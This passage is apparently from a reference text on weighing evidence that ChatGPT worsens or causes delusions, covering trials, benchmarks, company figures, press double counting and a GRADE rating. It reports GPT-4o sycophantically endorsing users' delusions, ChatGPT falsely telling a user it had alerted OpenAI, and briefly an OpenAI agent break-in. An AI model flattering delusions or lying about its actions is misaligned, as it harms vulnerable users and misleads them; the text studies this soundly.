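*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. These high rates are partly legitimate, because a company that expects a drug to fail has little reason to pay for a large trial of it. Only five of the 409 trials shared their data.

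Company funding doesn't always make results more favorable to the product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in early laboratory research on these cholesterol drugs, the average effect was nearly three times as large in studies without industry funding. A plausible explanation is that a company wants accurate results when deciding whether to fund expensive human trials, while an academic wants a striking result to publish. If so, the tests OpenAI runs to decide what to launch may be more trustworthy than the ones it publishes afterwards.

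### Few new figures in 2026

The October figures came with no earlier figures for comparison. Adler immediately complained that this made it impossible to tell whether things had improved, and asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. Georgetown Law (2025) objected to "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" and asked whether OpenAI would publish its clinicians' assessments.

OpenAI's later statements have not met these requests. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new count of users in distress. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that, when warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These results again come from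 OpenAI's own difficult tests, and OpenAI gave no figures on delusions. In August, *An Echo Chamber of One* still relied on the October 2025 estimates.

OpenAI can publish regular statistics when it wants to. In June 2026 it released a detailed series on ChatGPT's growth in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The lack of newer distress figures is only slight evidence that the rate has not fallen much, because a company facing dozens of lawsuits has reason to say less whatever its data show, and OpenAI had warned in October that changes in its methods might make later figures hard to compare. It is no evidence about whether ChatGPT causes the distress.

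In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's more general point that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Adler knows OpenAI from the inside, but he left as a critic, so he isn't a neutral source either.

### Checking from outside

Anyone can test a public chatbot. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps with invented users in a suicidal crisis, without the companies' help. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes with public transcripts and code, so others can repeat the audit. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk. Outsiders can use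 tests like these to check a company's claims about how its model behaves, but not its claims about how many users are ill.

Users can also hand over their own logs. Adler studied all the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose lawsuit says ChatGPT drew him into delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had alerted OpenAI to the conversation, a falsehood that a company's usage figures would not have revealed. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that Laura Reiley, whose daughter used ChatGPT before dying by suicide, has asked OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died.

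Outsiders need a company's own records to calculate rates and make comparisons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* calls for companies to share anonymised cases with independent researchers, including borderline cases as well as confirmed harms, because the borderline ones could show what pushes a user into harm. Its research team received money and computing credits from OpenAI. Outside scrutiny has some precedent in another area of safety. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its own investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the public did not have to rely on the company's account.

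A small audit of the 0.07% figure could be useful. Independent clinicians could read the conversations of 500 randomly chosen flagged users, with names removed. With the hypothetical detector, they would find only about 40 true cases, which would show that most flags were false.

Finding the cases that a detector misses is much harder. In the same example, it misses 100 people among almost ten million unflagged users, so the clinicians would have to read about a million users' conversations to find ten of them. An easier method is to run the detector on logs from patients whose diagnosis doctors have already confirmed and count how many it catches. But those patients are likely to be severe cases, so this would probably overstate the detector's sensitivity.

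## What trials and tests of model behaviour can show

OpenAI can count the users who show signs of psychosis, but it can't tell from that count how many of them would have been well without ChatGPT. A trial can answer that kind of question because it creates a comparison group. Suppose researchers randomly give a chatbot to 500 of 1,000 volunteers, 100 of whom already have early symptoms of psychosis. Each group should include about 50 people with symptoms, and the two numbers will differ by more than 19 in only about one trial in 20. Random assignment also tends to balance sleep, family history and every other trait, even those nobody thought to measure.

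Random assignment protects only comparisons between the groups as the researchers assigned them, not comparisons between participants who behaved differently during the trial. The protection weakens when people drop out, and it doesn't make volunteers representative of psychiatric patients.

### Nine groups, all using GPT-4o

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of ChatGPT's effects on well-being. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, paid people $100 to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with one of three kinds of conversation: any topic, a set personal topic each day (such as what the person was most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as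 how history shaped modern technology).

Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. None of the four main outcomes was about delusions.

Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using one compares with not using one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, loneliness fell over the semester among those who had the app, but it also fell, more slowly, among those who didn't. Measuring only the students with the app would therefore have overstated its effect.

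Every group also used the same model, so the trial can't show whether GPT-4o was worse than any other. It can show whether voice or topic mattered, but the team has published two different answers. According to one abstract, voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the same 981 people but reports that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

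Much of the difference probably arises because the analysis behind the positive findings controls for how long people used the chatbot each day. People in the engaging-voice groups averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes in the text groups, so the assigned mode affected how long people used it. At six minutes a day, the analysis is comparing an average user of the engaging voice with an unusually keen text user, which brings back the self-selection that random assignment had removed. It is safer to compare the groups as assigned and conclude that voice and topic made no detectable difference.

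Dropouts are a more serious problem, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the final results. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or returned a main survey more than 72 hours late, and a person who was becoming manic might well do either. If the chatbot had harmed one in 100 of the 1,558 missing people, the results would omit about 16 cases.

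### A correlation inside a trial

Both abstracts report that people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum that the researchers set, so this isn't a trial result.

Suppose one participant in ten goes through a break-up in the second week, talks to the chatbot more because they are upset, and ends the month lonelier. Random assignment spreads the break-ups evenly across the nine groups, but it can't do so between light and heavy users. Fang and colleagues controlled for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for break-ups that came later.

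In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found a similar link between very heavy use and signs of dependence among ordinary ChatGPT users. This makes the link unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, but it doesn't make a causal explanation much more likely, because unhappy people could turn to ChatGPT in both settings.

The link is also weak. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, people finished about 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely people's scores vary. A rise of 0.1 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.)

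### Word games, diaries and strangers

Two smaller trials did include people who weren't using a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Word games were a sensible comparison because both groups spent the same time typing alone on a device.

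Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships between the Replika users and the word-game players. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. Replika also did not prove more habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting.

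This is weak evidence that companion chatbots are harmless. With 155 people completing it, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.45 SD or more. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD with 80% probability, it would have needed nearly 1,600 people in each group.

The other trial shows that how helpful a chatbot appears depends on what it is compared with. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports an experiment with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after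 using it than after writing.

The chatbot was less effective against loneliness than another person and about as effective as a journal. The researchers stress that neither comparison shows the chatbot made anyone lonelier. Talking to a chatbot may be a loss for a student who gives up evenings with friends to do it, but perhaps not for one who has nobody to text.

### Larger trials

Researchers have since run larger trials that vary the chatbot features that people worry about. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder. This let them assign people to different levels of friendliness, from a model that avoided any personal relationship with the user to one that sought it. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults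 talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who used a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points out of 100. Attachment was greatest with moderately friendly models and lower with the most intense ones. Under GRADE, a dose-response gradient is a reason to raise a rating. But if moderate doses have the largest effect, an observational study that tests for a steady rise in harm with dose could miss a real harm.

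Four weeks of conversations had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health. The comparison group in a parallel trial also used the AI, but only for one short session, which is unlikely to matter a month later. Daily use also changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. This is interesting because belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme in the Human Line Project's reports, though a changed opinion on an open philosophical question is very different from a delusion.

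In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss everyday problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a small difference (0.20 SD). They didn't spend less time with other people. Because both groups used a chatbot, the difference in satisfaction reflects sycophancy and leaves out any effect the two chatbots shared.

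In the third large trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those blocked for 14 days became less lonely by 0.10 SD and reported seeing more people in person. Their emotional state didn't change detectably. The fall in loneliness was still present two weeks after they regained access.

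This is the best evidence so far that ordinary ChatGPT use makes people slightly lonelier, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and they earned an $80 bonus for complying for 14 days but only $5.71 for complying for one day. Perhaps as a result, 26% of the one-day group did not finish, compared with 14% of the other group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers statistically, but no adjustment can fully make up for them. The p-value of 0.03 implies a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero.

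Going without AI reduced loneliness by about the same amount whether people had used it a little or a lot each day. If heavy use caused the loneliness in the MIT trial, we would expect heavy users to benefit most from stopping. This is some reason to doubt that the MIT correlation is causal, although Zhao and colleagues relied on people's own estimates of their use and could have missed a modest difference.

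### How a trial can miss a rare harm

None of these trials reported that a chatbot made a participant psychotic. Even if the researchers had checked every participant and found no cases, the true rate of harm could still be high enough to alarm a regulator.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, which is close to

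3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here is what it gives for groups of different sizes:

| People using the chatbot | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|
| 78 (those who completed the Replika trial with the chatbot) | 3.8% |
| 981 (the MIT trial) | 0.3% |
| 2,028 (the main British trial) | 0.15% |
| 30,000 (an imaginary trial) | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.3% among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 2.7 million people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is well below the lowest rate the MIT trial could exclude. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include 0.7 such users on average, and about half of all trials of that size would include none.

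The rule of three makes the trials look more informative than they are, because it ignores how short they were. Suppose again that one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Among 981 people followed for 28 days, the expected number of episodes is 0.015. If a chatbot made such episodes ten times as common, the expected number would still be only 0.15, and there would be an 86% chance of seeing none. A trial like MIT's would therefore probably miss even a tenfold increase in the risk.

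Averages can also hide rare harm. If a chatbot made 999 people a little happier and one person psychotic, the average well-being score would probably go up. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of ChatGPT users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Those users matter most when judging whether a model causes harm, but a trial of ordinary volunteers may include hardly any of them.

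### Paid volunteers and people at risk

The trials are also what GRADE calls indirect evidence about delusions. Participants in the MIT trial talked to the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's case report recalled talking to a chatbot for five hours at night. A harm that requires hours of conversation and lost sleep wouldn't appear in the trial, however many people took part.

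Recruitment can unintentionally exclude vulnerable people. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who felt unable to give up ChatGPT for that amount, and those people may have the most to gain from stopping.

The MIT trial by Fang and colleagues did at least use GPT-4o, but their paper is dated 25 March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, so it can't show what that update did. For a company judging a model released in late 2026, the trial is even less direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues studied a modified version of another company's model, and Replika is a different product.

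The trials lasted between two and four weeks, whereas many of the reported delusions grew over months. Researchers who want to follow people for longer have mostly had to give up random assignment. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, apparently because heavy users spent less time with other people. But lonely people may also use companion chatbots for longer, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey.

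Researchers can't ethically assign a sycophantic chatbot to people with a history of psychosis, but they could test whether protecting them from one reduces relapses. For example, they could recruit patients who already use chatbots heavily and randomly offer half of them either a version that questions unusual beliefs or help with cutting down, while everyone keeps their usual care. If the protected group relapsed less often, that would be strong evidence that ordinary chatbot use had contributed to relapses. The trial could also be much smaller than one measuring first episodes among the public, because relapse is far more common among these patients.

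### When trials disagree

There are too few trials of chatbots and delusions to produce conflicting results, but trials of AI tutors, where the outcome is easier to measure, already have. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor raised pupils' maths scores by 0.26 SD, more than a typical year's progress. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that using Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an added AI tutor produced only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 SD.

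These results fall on both sides of no effect, so a GRADE panel that pooled them and used no effect as its threshold would downgrade the evidence for inconsistency unless it could explain the difference. The most obvious possible explanation is how students used the tutor. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while the Tennessee pupils seldom used the tutor, so that trial provides little evidence about the effects of regular use. The university students had access to a tutor throughout a course, and some may have let it do work they would otherwise have learned from.

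The comparisons differed too. The gains in Tennessee resembled those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, which suggests that the AI added little to a service that already worked. A tutor may add more in a school with fewer alternatives. The outcomes also differed, and a maths score and a final grade can measure different things. The university result comes from the classes of 30 instructors. Students in one class share a teacher, so a few unusual classes could affect the estimate more than the number of students suggests.

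There are only three trials, and they differ in at least four ways, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would randomly assign classes in the same schools to teacher-led or optional use of the same tutor. Until someone runs that test, the panel should avoid averaging the three results into a single effect of "AI tutoring", and a panel on chatbots should be just as wary of combining results for a companion app, a coding assistant and GPT-4o.

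### Tests without people

Many tests of chatbots involve no human participants, so researchers can safely include the most dangerous conversations. The simplest tests use single prompts. In one experiment reported in JAMA Network, three versions of ChatGPT responded to psychotic statements. Single-prompt tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but delusions usually develop over long conversations.

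The length of a conversation can affect test results. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before a test item in *DelusionEval*, the model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of behaviour in the "delusional" category by about four percentage points. A test based on short conversations therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is after weeks of use.

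In *DelusionEval*, the tested model's replies never affect the rest of the conversation. After each reply, the test returns to the original transcript, in which the user responds to the original chatbot. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it also means the test can't show whether a more sceptical model would have changed the user's mind at the start or driven the user to another chatbot.

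In the original conversations, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the replies tested showed "delusional" behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50.3%. Some of this fall was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen passages that contained the behaviour, and replies that vary by chance will look less extreme the second time. But ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of earlier chats, which the test lacked, may also have made the original replies worse. If so, the test understates what users saw.

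Other researchers simulate the user. Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave models the history of one simulated conversation and coded 200 replies by hand, according to Moore and colleagues. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two of the researchers, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, checked whether simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions, rating each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. This confirms that individual messages express what was intended, but not that a deluded person would react to the chatbot as the simulated user does.

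Researchers can use scripted users to test one situation thousands of times. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 conversations in which a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended help at first. The average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending outside help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

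Nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat advice to seek outside help, so these results don't show that the newer models are more dangerous. A suicidal person might ring a helpline after the fifth suggestion or close the app after the second. The chatbot that repeated the advice most often hardly ever asked about the user's safety once the subject had changed. The Claude models soon stopped recommending outside help, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Ranking these chatbots by the harm they do would require knowing how people respond to them.

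### From the reply to the reader

Even when everyone agrees which behaviour is bad, its frequency is a poor guide to the amount of harm. *DelusionEval* reports rates of "delusional" behaviour of 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Assume, unrealistically, that each reply is independent of the others. If one bad reply in 20 is enough to harm a vulnerable user, GPT-4o will almost certainly produce one and GPT-5.4 will do so 97% of the time, so the newer model is hardly any safer. If harm instead takes ten bad replies in a row, the chance that any given ten replies are all bad is about one in 1,000 for GPT-4o and less than one in 100 million for GPT-5.4, which makes the newer model almost completely safe.

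*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested part of the missing step. An earlier version, posted in 2025, reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot was sycophantic. People who got the sycophantic one became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

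This is good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can affect what people believe and intend, at least for a few minutes. However, in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with a neutral one. These results are compatible, because someone can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person more. But they suggest that the effect depends on what researchers measure and on how the comparison chatbot behaves.

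The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to the question of delusions, because it measured how certain people felt about their own views after each conversation. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than users of the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one. Pushback from a chatbot may therefore lower certainty more than flattery raises it. However, the participants discussed matters such as careers and personal habits, and the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

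## Combining sources that are not independent: a worked grading

A safety team judging whether ChatGPT caused delusions has to combine studies, lawsuits and company figures, because none of them is enough to settle the question alone. One event can lead to a news story, a lawsuit, an analysis of the chat log and a database entry, so the team first has to work out how many separate events its documents describe.

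### One event, many documents

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, has sued OpenAI and appeared in the news, and Steven Adler has analysed his conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuit, the news reports and the analysis all describe the same case of suspected harm. Adler's analysis adds valuable detail by showing what ChatGPT wrote, but it isn't evidence of a second case.

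Some overlaps are impossible for outsiders to detect. Plaintiffs may also have filled in the Human Line Project's online form. The organisation removed names and contact details before it gave the reports to Morrin and colleagues, so the researchers could not compare the reports with the lawsuits.

Alexandre Hudon's team found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Their full review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), reports that 57.4% of cases with complete data (35 of 61) were deaths by suicide. Since there were only 36 cases, the 61 must be articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. For example, if ten of the 36 cases were suicides with an average of 3.5 articles each, and the other 26 cases had one article each, suicides would make up 57% of the 61 articles but only 28% of the cases.

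Lawsuits also drive much of the coverage. Of the 45 articles that Hudon's team could code for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A complaint gives journalists a ready-made story, often with quotable transcripts, and few seem to have looked much further. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for the harm. The team writes in Stuff (2026) that the media often blame AI "despite limited supporting evidence". An article that repeats a complaint's account of what caused an illness adds no evidence for that account. The eight state complaints of October 2026 don't corroborate one another either. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints came from the same lawyers and share long passages.

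A claim can also get stronger as people repeat it. Østergaard's team said that the Danish patient notes were not evidence of a causal effect. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that the records revealed "instances where interacting with these programs reinforced false beliefs". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents. According to its entry on the study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The entry has a label saying that AI generated the text and a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but anyone who only counts the incidents in the database will miss both.

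The database treats lawsuits in the same way. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* first describes what seven plaintiffs allege. A few lines later, it states as fact that ChatGPT use is "directly linked" to the suicides and crises.

Scientific reviews can recycle press coverage too. No case reports had been published when Hamilton Morrin began a review for *Lancet Psychiatry*, according to the technology news site DIGIT. He analysed 20 media reports instead, and the press then covered his review under the headline *First major study on ‘AI psychosis’ suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*. Another review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, draws on media accounts, court documents and a compilation of cases by Morrin's team. Someone who added up the press stories, the court documents and both reviews could count the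 same person four times.

Even careful studies come in more than one version. A preprint of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, covers records up to 1 April 2026, and the journal article covers them up to 15 April. Both report 28 patients with AI psychosis, almost certainly the same people.

The remedy is to list events instead of documents, and to note whether each document's writer observed anything first-hand. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026) checked for studies with overlapping authors, data or designs. When several reports seemed to use the same sample, it kept the most complete or relevant one.

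### What a copy is worth

The cost of double counting is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. To update the odds, multiply them by how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false).

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, and a report supporting it would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. Each independent report then triples the odds. Three of them multiply the odds by 27, which makes the claim 87% probable. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the odds triple only once, and the probability is 43%.

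| Three reports | Odds multiply by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 27 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Second and third each have a 50% chance of being copies | 5.3 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Second and third are copies | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since journalists often rely on an earlier story but sometimes do their own checking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second report copies the first. It would then appear 80% of the time if the claim were true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 60% of the time if it were false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.33, and so does the third.

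Independent reports can also be weak evidence. Some ChatGPT users would have become deluded without it, so a report that one user became deluded multiplies the odds that ChatGPT causes delusions by little more than one.

### Triangulation

Two sources can be independent and still be wrong for the same reason. Agreement counts for more when the sources have different biases, especially biases in opposite directions. Epidemiologists deliberately combine such sources, a method they call triangulation.

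Research on breastfeeding is an example. In Britain, better-off mothers breastfeed more, so their children might do better for other reasons. In the Brazilian city of Pelotas, breastfeeding had little to do with income. Breastfed children were slimmer in a British study but not in the Pelotas study, and they had higher IQs in both. This suggested that breastfeeding raised IQ but did not make children slimmer. A trial in Belarus that randomly assigned hospitals to promote breastfeeding found the same pattern.

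News stories, lawsuits and the Human Line Project's reports mostly begin with someone who already believes that a chatbot did harm, so their agreement adds little evidence. The agreement between OpenAI and its critics that GPT-4o was sycophantic counts for more, because OpenAI had a strong motive to deny it.

Simulations share a different weakness. *AI Psychosis* (2026) measured delusion-related language in conversations between chatbots and simulated users built from old Reddit posts. The researchers warn that the chatbot and the language model playing the user may simply have reinforced each other. Ten more simulations with the same design could have the same fault.

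Hospital records are a better check on the press, because the patients came for treatment and not to complain about a chatbot. The check is only partly independent, since news stories may have prompted staff to ask about chatbots. John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, read those stories and expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but according to the Harvard Gazette, it never came. His experience probably understates the number of cases, because patients may not mention chatbots unless asked, while press reports tend to overstate it. Torous thinks chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in people with no history of it, and more often amplify or feature in existing delusions. The Vanderbilt records fit that view, although the researchers there sorted patients into the same categories that Torous's team uses.

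### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

The timing of the cases does not by itself show that GPT-4o caused the harm. In the Human Line Project's data, 86 of the 185 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. Morrin and colleagues note the coincidence, but also that ChatGPT gained memory across chats the same month and that chatbot use was growing. They date the first media reports of such delusions to April too. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so the timing is not evidence against the original version.

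Each explanation makes further predictions that someone could check:

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | Cases rise soon after the update, and only among ChatGPT users |
| Memory across chats | Cases rise among users with memory turned on, and stay high after OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Growing use | Cases rise for other chatbots too, and keep rising in 2026 |
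| Press attention | Reports cluster in mid-2025, but medical notes written at the time do not |

The form itself could also have produced the cluster, because it collected reports only from August 2025 until early February 2026. In a simple example, the same number of people fall ill every month, and each is equally likely to be ready to report it three, four, five or six months later. Someone who fell ill in January 2025 would be ready before the form opened, and someone who fell ill in November would be ready after it closed. May, June and July are the only months in which everyone who fell ill would find the form open. As a result, 83% of the reported cases would have begun between April and September, even though the illness was no more common in those months.

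Real people don't report on such a neat schedule, but the example shows that reports can cluster in the middle of 2025 without a special cause. The timing is therefore very weak evidence against the update. OpenAI could learn much more by comparing users who had memory turned on with users who had it turned off.

### How other reviewers have used GRADE

No published review appears to have used GRADE to rate the evidence that chatbots cause delusions. Narrative reviews discuss the evidence without rating it. *An Echo Chamber of One* describes a causal relationship as "yet to be established". *Characterizing the spiral* leaves open whether AI triggered the delusions, amplified them or merely became part of an illness that was already developing.

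*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* provides the nearest formal rating. It covers 66 studies of tasks such as diagnosis and patient education, and rates certainty as generally low, partly because 37 of the studies used simulations or invented cases. It excludes self-help use of chatbots outside clinical care, and most of the reported delusions arose during such use.

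The evidence of benefit is rated no higher. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials, so its rating started at high. The reviewers then downgraded it to very low for very serious inconsistency, serious imprecision and suspected publication bias. Core GRADE discourages taking off two levels for inconsistency, but taking off one level for each of the three problems also gives a rating of very low.

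The ratings below are this reference's own. Another panel could reasonably reach different ones.

### The behaviour of GPT-4o

A panel has to include a number in the behaviour claim before rating it. Here the claim is that, in long conversations with users who expressed delusions, GPT-4o endorsed or encouraged the delusions in at least one in 20 of its replies.

There are four main pieces of evidence. Moore and colleagues found "delusional" behaviour in about half of GPT-4o's replies in *DelusionEval*. They also found it in most of the replies they tested from the original conversations. OpenAI admitted that the model had been sycophantic. In an August 2025 experiment described in JAMA Network, clinicians judged many of GPT-4o's answers to 79 psychotic prompts inappropriate or only partly appropriate, without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written each reply.

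The starting level is debatable, but high is fairer than low for a test in which the researcher chooses the prompts and can give every model the same ones. The usual reason for starting observational studies at low is that people choose their own exposure, which doesn't happen in such a test. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of chatbots' answers about dental braces, started at low because all its studies were observational.

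Taking GRADE's five grounds for downgrading in turn:

- **Risk of bias.** Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had already gone wrong, which raises the measured rate. It would have to raise it tenfold to bring a true rate of 5% up to 50%, which seems implausible. No downgrade.
- **Inconsistency.** Every source found the behaviour, though they measured it differently. No downgrade.
- **Indirectness.** The prompts were single messages and *DelusionEval* lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions, but the original conversations were long and came from real users. No downgrade.
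- **Imprecision.** The measured rates are far above 5%. No downgrade.
- **Publication bias.** Unpublished tests in which GPT-4o did well would not cancel out the conversations in which it did badly. No downgrade.

The final rating is high. A rater who followed the orthodontic review would start at low and stay there. Another might lower the rating one level, to moderate, because the long conversations came from so few people, all of whom had reported harm.

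> In long conversations with users who expressed delusions, GPT-4o almost certainly (95–99%) endorsed or encouraged the delusions in at least one reply in 20. Confidence in this judgement is high because tests, real conversations and OpenAI's admission all support it and have different biases.

The finding most likely to lower the rating would come from a random sample of GPT-4o's conversations with deluded users. If independent clinicians found the behaviour in fewer than 5% of the model's replies in that sample, the published conversations would be very unusual.

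### Whether ChatGPT can worsen or cause delusions

For general causation, the comparison is with the same people using no chatbot for a year, and the threshold is no effect. Worsening an existing delusion and causing a new one are separate outcomes, but they get the same GRADE rating here because the evidence on both is so poor.

A panel could reach a rating from studies of patients or from trials of sycophantic chatbots. The patient studies are the case reports, the Danish and Vanderbilt record searches and the Human Line Project's reports. In the trials, Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with one made people no more certain of their views than a neutral chatbot did.

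| Step | Studies of patients | Trials of sycophantic chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Low: observational | High: randomised |
| Risk of bias | Down one: no comparison with similar people who did not use chatbots | No downgrade: chance decided who used which chatbot |
| Inconsistency | Cannot judge: no estimates of effect to compare | Down one: one trial found an effect on certainty and the other did not |
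| Indirectness | Already at the bottom: some patients used other chatbots | Down two: healthy people's opinions are not delusions |
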